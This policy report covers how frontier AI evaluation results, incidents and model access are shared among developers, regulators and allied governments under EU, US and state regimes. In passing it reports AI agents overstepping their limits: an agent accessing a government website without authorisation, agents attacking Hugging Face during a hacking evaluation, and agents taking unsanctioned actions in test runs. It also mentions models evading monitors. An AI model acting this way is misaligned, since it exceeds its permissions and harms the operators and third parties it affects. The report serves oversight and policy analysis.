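More recent evidence concerns ordinary government systems. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said an OpenAI agent had accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also said AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two British government pilots. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50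 days to eight. Eight days is still a long time if an attacker has an AI model that can exploit a flaw within hours.

These cases don't prove that governments are worse than independent evaluators at keeping secrets, and nobody has comparable figures for the two groups. Governments hold far more secrets and attract more capable thieves. A small evaluator might not notice a break-in, or might not have to disclose it.

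A classified facility still seems the best place for details that could help someone build a weapon, because the people who need to see them often already have clearances. For most other results, a developer should judge recipients by their security practices. A nonprofit that deletes its transcripts and closes old accounts may be safer than a government office that keeps everything on an ordinary network.

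### Ways to share less

A developer can avoid some of these risks by letting evaluators work without taking the model or the records away. The simplest method is to have them test on the developer's premises, using its computers. This protects the model's weights and makes it harder to copy large numbers of transcripts, though evaluators can still remember what they saw.

An evaluator that works on a developer's premises gives up some independence. It relies on the developer for equipment and may be unable to check its work later if the records stay behind. The developer may also be able to watch how it tests. METR accepted some of these drawbacks at OpenAI because the records it wanted were there. A government that wants to ask classified questions would find them harder to accept, because it would have to bring its secrets into a company's building.

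A secure enclave could help a developer and an evaluator keep the model and the test questions secret from each other. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. In a typical arrangement, the developer and evaluator first agree on a testing program. The chip then produces a signed statement that identifies the program running inside. After both sides check the statement, the developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions. Only the outputs that the program allows, such as the scores, leave the enclave.

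Running an evaluation inside a chip's secure enclave protects the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. It could also let the evaluator measure the model's internal states without getting a copy of the model. But the evaluator must decide much of the test in advance and can't freely follow up on a surprising answer. If the transcripts stay inside the enclave, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal or a broken test. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

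In March 2026, CAISI began exploring another approach with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes their research agreement on how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. The work builds on OpenMined's PySyft software, which ExecutiveGov says lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or obtaining a copy.

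With PySyft, a researcher typically writes an analysis using fake data that has the same structure as the real data. The data's owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns the approved answer. An evaluator could use this to count how often a model tried to evade its monitors while the developer kept its users' conversations private.

But this method lets evaluators search only for things they have thought of. A count of break-ins, for example, would not have explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The owner's checks also take time, and the evaluator has to trust that the owner ran the code on the complete data. The agreement with OpenMined is for research, so it isn't yet evidence that the method works for testing dangerous capabilities.

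Even a count can reveal something about an individual if someone asks enough slightly different questions. Differential privacy, which Hurel and colleagues include among their remedies, reduces this risk by adding random noise to each answer. At one common setting, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That hardly matters if the true count is 5,000, but if it is 2, the evaluator might see 0 or 4. The method is therefore better suited to measuring common behaviour than rare events, which are often what safety evaluators are looking for.

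None of these methods helps when the recipient needs the dangerous details. A software maintainer can't repair a flaw from a score or a noisy count. The developer then has to send the details, and can only limit who receives them and how long recipients keep them.

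## What must developers report now, and to whom?

Developers chose most of the recipients described so far. But the European Union and several US states now require developers to report certain information to a specific office. The US federal government has mostly asked for cooperation instead.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that today's frontier models exceed. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office should therefore know about a frontier model before its release, although the notice reveals little about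 what the model can do.

The EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers of such models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which includes evaluation results, and to provide it when the AI Office asks. They don't have to send the office every result unless asked.

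The duty to report without being asked comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Under the Act's *Article 55*, a developer that neither signs an approved code nor follows a European standard has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

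A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model. It covers what the model can do, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, so it sees details that developers usually leave out of public reports.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help a reader check the developer's interpretation of a score, but they are too few to reveal rare behaviour. In the UK AISI cyber test of August 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. A random sample of five runs would have about a 65% chance of including none of those 10. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

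The report is due by the day of release. A developer can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends a shorter interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Either way, the office has almost no time to object before people start using the model, and a defender who got the results from the office would get them late. Signatories give some earlier notice in their safety frameworks, where they must estimate when their future models might reach a higher level of risk. Such an estimate could be very useful to a health or cyber agency, but the Code binds developers, so it doesn't require the AI Office to pass the estimate on.

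Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a developer can skip this step if its model is demonstrably as safe as another model, or if the developer can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules. Their access, which on paper is close to AL3, can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

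The exemption for failed searches could become a loophole, because few organisations can do this work and several of the best are already busy inside Anthropic and OpenAI. To prevent this, the Code calls for an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Developers send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office along with their own, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. Developers negotiate those agreements, so they may still have some influence over what the office reads.

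Incidents have their own deadlines. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Code sets a limit for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
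- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A test score isn't an incident, however alarming it is, so these deadlines don't speed up the reporting of a dangerous capability.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential material it receives. It also allows the Commission to exchange such material with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

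The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, gain access to a model, order its recall, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

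Access is probably the most useful of these powers, since it lets the AI Office run its own test when it doubts a report. The office probably has few staff who can test a frontier model, but the Act lets it appoint independent experts to do so, and a scientific panel of outside specialists can alert it to risks. No other regime gives a public body as much material together with the right to check it.

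### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of certain safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary and concentrates on hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires several agencies to create a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold for it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The director of NIST has only a consulting role in this work, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

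Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving access to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, even if the public release comes later. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else in April. The government could have it from 30 January, at least two months before most users. Judging by UK AISI's 2024 schedule, that is enough time for automated tests and some deeper ones, and it would let officials warn defenders before the public release.

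Under this arrangement, the government receives the model and runs its own evaluations, guided by the NSA's knowledge of real attackers. The order doesn't require a developer to hand over its own evaluations, but officials may still ask for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results (records of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour).

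Who would receive the government's findings is less clear. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling Congress, allied governments or the public. The framework that the administration completed in August may have more detailed rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported at the time that talks on the next steps were under way.

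The order also leaves out biological and chemical weapons. A model that was excellent at helping someone enhance a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's separate agreements with developers can cover other risks, but these are voluntary too.

Defenders may benefit more from a different part of the order. It directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software vulnerabilities, check them and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse is a sensible place to send the details of a working attack because the recipients can fix the flaw. The Congressional Research Service points out, however, that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget, and that large collections of sensitive data in federal systems could attract thieves.

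All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export-control law.

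That order came before the framework existed, so it can't have been a punishment for staying out. Still, any company that saw what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to refuse a request. Even if this pressure works, it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because it leaves developers unsure exactly what they must report and places no duty on officials to handle the material properly.

The government has also begun to define which incidents concern it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's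 new name for AI.) A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, so both should capture the events from which evaluators could learn most.

Congress is considering stricter rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about the models' training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the models, and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

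Unlike the executive order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about weapons, but his argument is weaker for loss of control.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it is a single page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

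Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee all this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The committee will "receive reports" from the internal teams and the outside auditors, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The four layers include no report to the government or the public. If an auditor found a dangerous capability, the company's own directors could decide whether anyone else learned about it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method,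 so a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

The companies and the administration met on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have no right to know what the auditor found.

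The same meeting showed that findings can reach the government even when developers have no formal duty to report them. The government had evidently learned enough about AI companies' recent discoveries concerning cryptography to form a view. According to the White House, officials and companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

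### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

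The public is therefore the main recipient under SB 53, but two kinds of report go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of its models. This duty is unusual, and it is valuable because rules that apply only at release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

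Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, but the office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

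The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation designed to test hacking skill rather than to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. The attack would clearly be an incident under the federal definition of October, but reporting under that definition is voluntary.

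The Office of Emergency Services may also struggle to make good use of what it receives. The office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff should understand a report about a break-in. But SB 53 doesn't require it to employ anyone who has evaluated a frontier model, and gives it no access to the models. Staff without that experience could easily read a short summary of a risk assessment, but would find it hard to question.

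Developers still have to be careful about what they publish, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including violations of the developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

Two newer California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, both as drafted in 2025, concern the people who check developers. SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and these organisations would report each year to the legislature and the attorney general. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would create a way to report auditors' misconduct. Certifiers could supply expertise that the Office of Emergency Services lacks, but their annual reports would be better suited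 to improving the law than to warning anyone about a particular model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but the reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already requires those companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience handling sensitive reports quickly. A dedicated office is also more likely to build up knowledge of AI than one that must also respond to emergencies. But the department could still struggle to interpret a transcript of an AI agent, even if it handles bank reports well.

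Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. These could partly make up for a lack of expertise in government, since an auditor with access to a developer's records can test the developer's claims before officials read them. The audits' value to the state depends on whether officials get the full report or only its conclusion.

Congress could still override some of these laws. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the bill. It would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

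### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks include some promises to share results with governments or outside testers. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would still score only 54%.

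These scores measure what companies have written, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. For anyone hoping to receive a result, the exact wording is more informative. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, and often could not tell who had the final say. Three frameworks from 2025 illustrate the problem:

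- Google DeepMind's framework applied to a model that had reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company would then "aim to share" information with appropriate government authorities, and this "may include" evaluation results.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised independent testing of dangerous capabilities if OpenAI thought that a release warranted it, and then only "when available and feasible".
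- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer. The company "will notify" a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protections than its ordinary standard. But the policy did not specify what the notice had to contain, so a single sentence might have been enough.

Google DeepMind's promise covers only "unmitigated" risk, so it doesn't apply if the company believes its safeguards are good enough. Yet that belief is one of the main things a government evaluator would want to check. A better trigger would be the capability itself, as in Anthropic's policy, because the company would then have to report however confident it was in its safeguards.

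Companies also change their commitments. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change. SB 53 should make such changes easier to notice, because it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because they can now be fined for breaking them. A promise to share something "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A law that specified the minimum content of a notice to the government would remove much of this incentive.

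### A dangerous finding before release

The reporting regimes leave a gap before release, when a warning would be most useful. For example, a developer might find in March that an unreleased model can substantially help someone enhance a pathogen, and plan to release the model in June with safeguards.

The EU AI Office may already know that the model exists, but the test results aren't due until June. Executive Order 14409 doesn't apply, because the finding has nothing to do with hacking. Under the accord, an auditor's report would go to the board. California's Office of Emergency Services might get a summary in the spring, if the developer has assessed the risk from using the model internally as well as from releasing it. New York would receive no report, since there has been no incident.

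None of these rules guarantees that a public health agency would hear about the finding before release. The developer could tell CAISI or UK AISI, or either body might discover the problem itself if it had early access. That body could then warn the health authorities. Doing so would be right, but it depends on the developer's choice and on relationships that either side can end. A cyber finding is somewhat more likely to reach defenders through the NSA or the Treasury's clearinghouse, but again only if the developer volunteers it.

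| Regime | Who reports | What | To whom | When | Confidentiality | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Notice of the model, serious incidents, documentation including test results | European Commission, through the AI Office | Notice within two weeks, incidents without undue delay, documentation on request | Article 78 protects trade secrets and other sensitive material | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |
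| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Full Model Report, external evaluators' reports, safety framework | AI Office, with some summaries for the public | Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later | Unredacted for the AI Office, redacted for the public | Voluntary to sign, but non-signatories must show compliance another way |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | NSA and other federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Terms in an unpublished framework | No |
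| White House accord | Internal teams and external auditors | Whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's own board | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No duty to publish | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frameworks and risk summaries, internal-use assessments, critical safety incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release, every three months, and within 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Public documents can be redacted, and reports to the office are exempt from records requests | Yes, since January 2026 |
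| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incidents | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | Public documents can be redacted | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Varies, and may include evaluation results | Governments or outside evaluators | Usually when the developer judges that its conditions are met | The developer decides | Mostly no, though California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework |

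## Should allied governments get access at the same time as the developer's own?

Most frontier developers are American, but attackers can use their models against any country, and one of the best-resourced government evaluators is British. Since at least September 2026, UK AISI's access to American models has depended on the White House as well as the developers' consent.

### How UK AISI lost access

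In the first half of 2026, UK AISI was treated much like an American evaluator. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By then the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, but only approved US organisations got Mythos 5 back, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. UK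 AISI could still test the model.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to US organisations, and this time UK AISI did not get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable US organisations reportedly had access. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

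Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee later that month. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had also helped to halt CAISI's reports.

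### What is confirmed

Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, and de Zoete's letter says Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to it.

Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. The request was very likely real, since the sources include officials from both governments. But nobody has published its wording, so outsiders don't know how long the US review was meant to take or what would happen if it ran late.

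It is less certain that the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Butcher writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that a White House order prompted it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners, which suggests the government had some say. But Anthropic has given no reason for excluding the institute. A limit on customers doesn't fully explain the exclusion, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar limit (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic also hasn't linked the decision to the institute's findings about Mythos 5's behaviour in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

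### The October reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He therefore did not confirm that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

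UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest it has kept its access to OpenAI's models, but the arrangement is fragile. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

In November a committee of MPs listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, and called for a new regulator separate from UK AISI. It also wants model access on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But it could not override an American export order, and a developer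 that could not comply with both would probably stop selling in Britain.

### The American reason and the British reply

The senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models. This is reasonable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can also help fix them, and the government benefits from having it before attackers do.

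But this is a better reason to delay a release to hundreds of companies than to exclude a small group of government testers. Britain and the United States already exchange very sensitive intelligence. UK AISI's August incident is also a weak reason to exclude government testers, because Irregular's tests had similar failures.

The official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but US testers could have gone first, so the claim may be true. If so, giving the developer's own government access first needn't prevent an ally from testing a model before release, provided the first review ends early enough.

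The British government replied that the risks cross borders and that "no country can tackle them alone". That is true of software flaws, since British and American organisations use many of the same products, and of agents that escape control, such as the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website. An American model can harm an ally whether or not the ally has had a chance to test it.

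Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more exclusions. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern those models from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his prediction, but restoring what had been routine access took high-level lobbying.

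### What a delay costs

A delay does the most harm when the ally is better at testing than the developer's own government. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the paper on auditing, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. UK AISI's larger budget and staff make that plausible.

Suppose the US team has a 50% chance of finding a serious problem in a new model and the British team has a 70% chance. If only the US team tests the model before release, half of such problems go unnoticed. If both teams test it and their chances are independent, only 15% do. Even if the US team would find nothing that the British team missed, only 30% go unnoticed. These numbers are invented, but adding a strong second tester helps a great deal unless it would miss the same problems as the first.

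Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days for the American review. If British testing started only after that and took three weeks, the developer would have to wait 51 days for both results instead of 30. It would have a strong incentive to release the model without waiting for the British results.

A delay after release leaves defenders less time to prepare. About six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported change in US policy, or between a fifth and a third of the 4 to 7 months that open-weight models take to catch up in cyber ability. Britain can't easily spare that time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. No evidence links the withheld models to these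 attacks.

### The European Union's access

The EU waited much longer. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026. In late May, after EU lobbying, it proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of access, and the US restrictions complicated the talks. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

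ENISA's first Mythos model therefore arrived about five months after the original preview and was already out of date. The model is still useful for finding flaws in European systems, but five months may be long enough for open-weight models to catch up with the preview. OpenAI had been quicker, and ENISA already had its models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

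The Commission's confirmation concerned only ENISA, which is separate from the EU AI Office. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tested a Mythos model itself. The office can now demand access, but the AI Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, so a model available only to US organisations may fall outside it. Even if the Act applied, Anthropic could face a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it.

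### Sharing findings between institutes

A government that keeps a model to itself can still warn its allies about what it found. The main forum for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes that took that name in December 2025. At the network's first meeting in 2024, members agreed to share research, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". Each member can therefore decide what is appropriate and does not have to explain a refusal.

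Some institutes have more information to share than others. Thurnherr (2025) explains in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes hold more because frontier developers operate in their countries, which gives them more direct access. UK AISI's size and experience also help, since institutes produce much of the useful information themselves, such as test methods.

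Thurnherr would sort information by whether it is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. Institutes would freely share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, once a model is released, test results. By default, they would not share pre-release results or access to unreleased models with the whole network, though they might share them with a trusted ally.

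Her caution is sensible, because developers could stop cooperating with an institute that leaked their plans. It also means that the network isn't designed to give early warnings. Smaller members have to wait for a model's release, or hope that Britain or the United States will tell them about it privately. When UK AISI loses access to a model, these members lose one of their two most likely sources of early information.

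Thurnherr recognised that the two institutes might lose their advantage. Britain's advantage was always weaker because, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three orders of access

Giving the home government access first is easiest to justify for models that could help someone build a weapon or attack government networks. The home government has the most legal power over the developer, and the US government also has classified knowledge that can improve the tests. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that early access helps the US government protect its people, economy and critical infrastructure. But everyone else then depends on how good the first tester is and whether it shares its findings. CAISI's troubles in 2026 are a reason to worry about relying on it alone.

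**An ally could get access first where it is more skilled, so that the best test comes first.** For example, UK AISI might start with attacks on simulated networks while the US started with tests related to nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the White House agreeing to the British part, because a foreign government would learn about weaknesses in American systems before it did. The US can also stop a developer from giving an ally access first, as the June export order showed. This division of work is more realistic if both governments have the model and each leads the tests it does best.

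Giving an ally access at the same time as the developer's own government seems the best default if the ally can test a model well and keep it secure. It provides a second opinion before release without making the developer wait longer, and British and American testers have already worked this way on OpenAI's o1. Some tests would overlap, but Thurnherr notes that this can be valuable in a young field, where several institutes should check important results. The main drawbacks are a second place from which the model could leak and more work for the developer's staff.

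If the White House insists on going first, it should have a short, fixed head start that ends automatically. If that head start took up one week of a 30-day window, UK AISI would still have 23 days, enough for much of its usual testing. An ally that can't run such tests would gain little from early access to the model and mainly needs a prompt warning about what those who did the testing found.

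## How do the main proposals divide results among recipients?

Allies that can't test a model depend on someone else to warn them, as do most hospitals, utilities and software maintainers. Four proposals and one working agreement between developers set out who should receive which results. They differ mainly because each tries to help a different group.

### Responsible reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides information by subject. Only governments would receive information on development and deployment, which covers how a developer trains its models, what training it plans next and how customers use its products. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on risks and mitigations. Information on risks covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents,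 including near-misses. Information on mitigations covers safeguards, alignment methods and the company's own risk management.

This division is partly commercial. Rivals could copy a training method, but they also need to know about dangers that might appear in their own models. Only developers that contribute reports would receive any, which gives companies a reason to join. However, this would withhold warnings from developers that refuse to report, including careless ones that may need them most.

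Under the framework, a government recipient should have good security, technical competence, independence, and the staff and legal authority to respond. Without that authority, an agency could understand a result but be unable to act on it. Kolt and colleagues admit that governments would have to build this combination of capacities. They also suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients in their own fields than one central office.

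Two appendices show how the division would work in practice. In the cyber appendix, only the government would learn where the developer's data centres are and which known flaws remain in the software the developer uses. That is sensible, since both would help a thief steal the model. But other developers and outside experts would get the results of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a company's systems. Those results can also reveal unrepaired flaws, so these recipients could learn of a flaw that the appendix reserves for the government.

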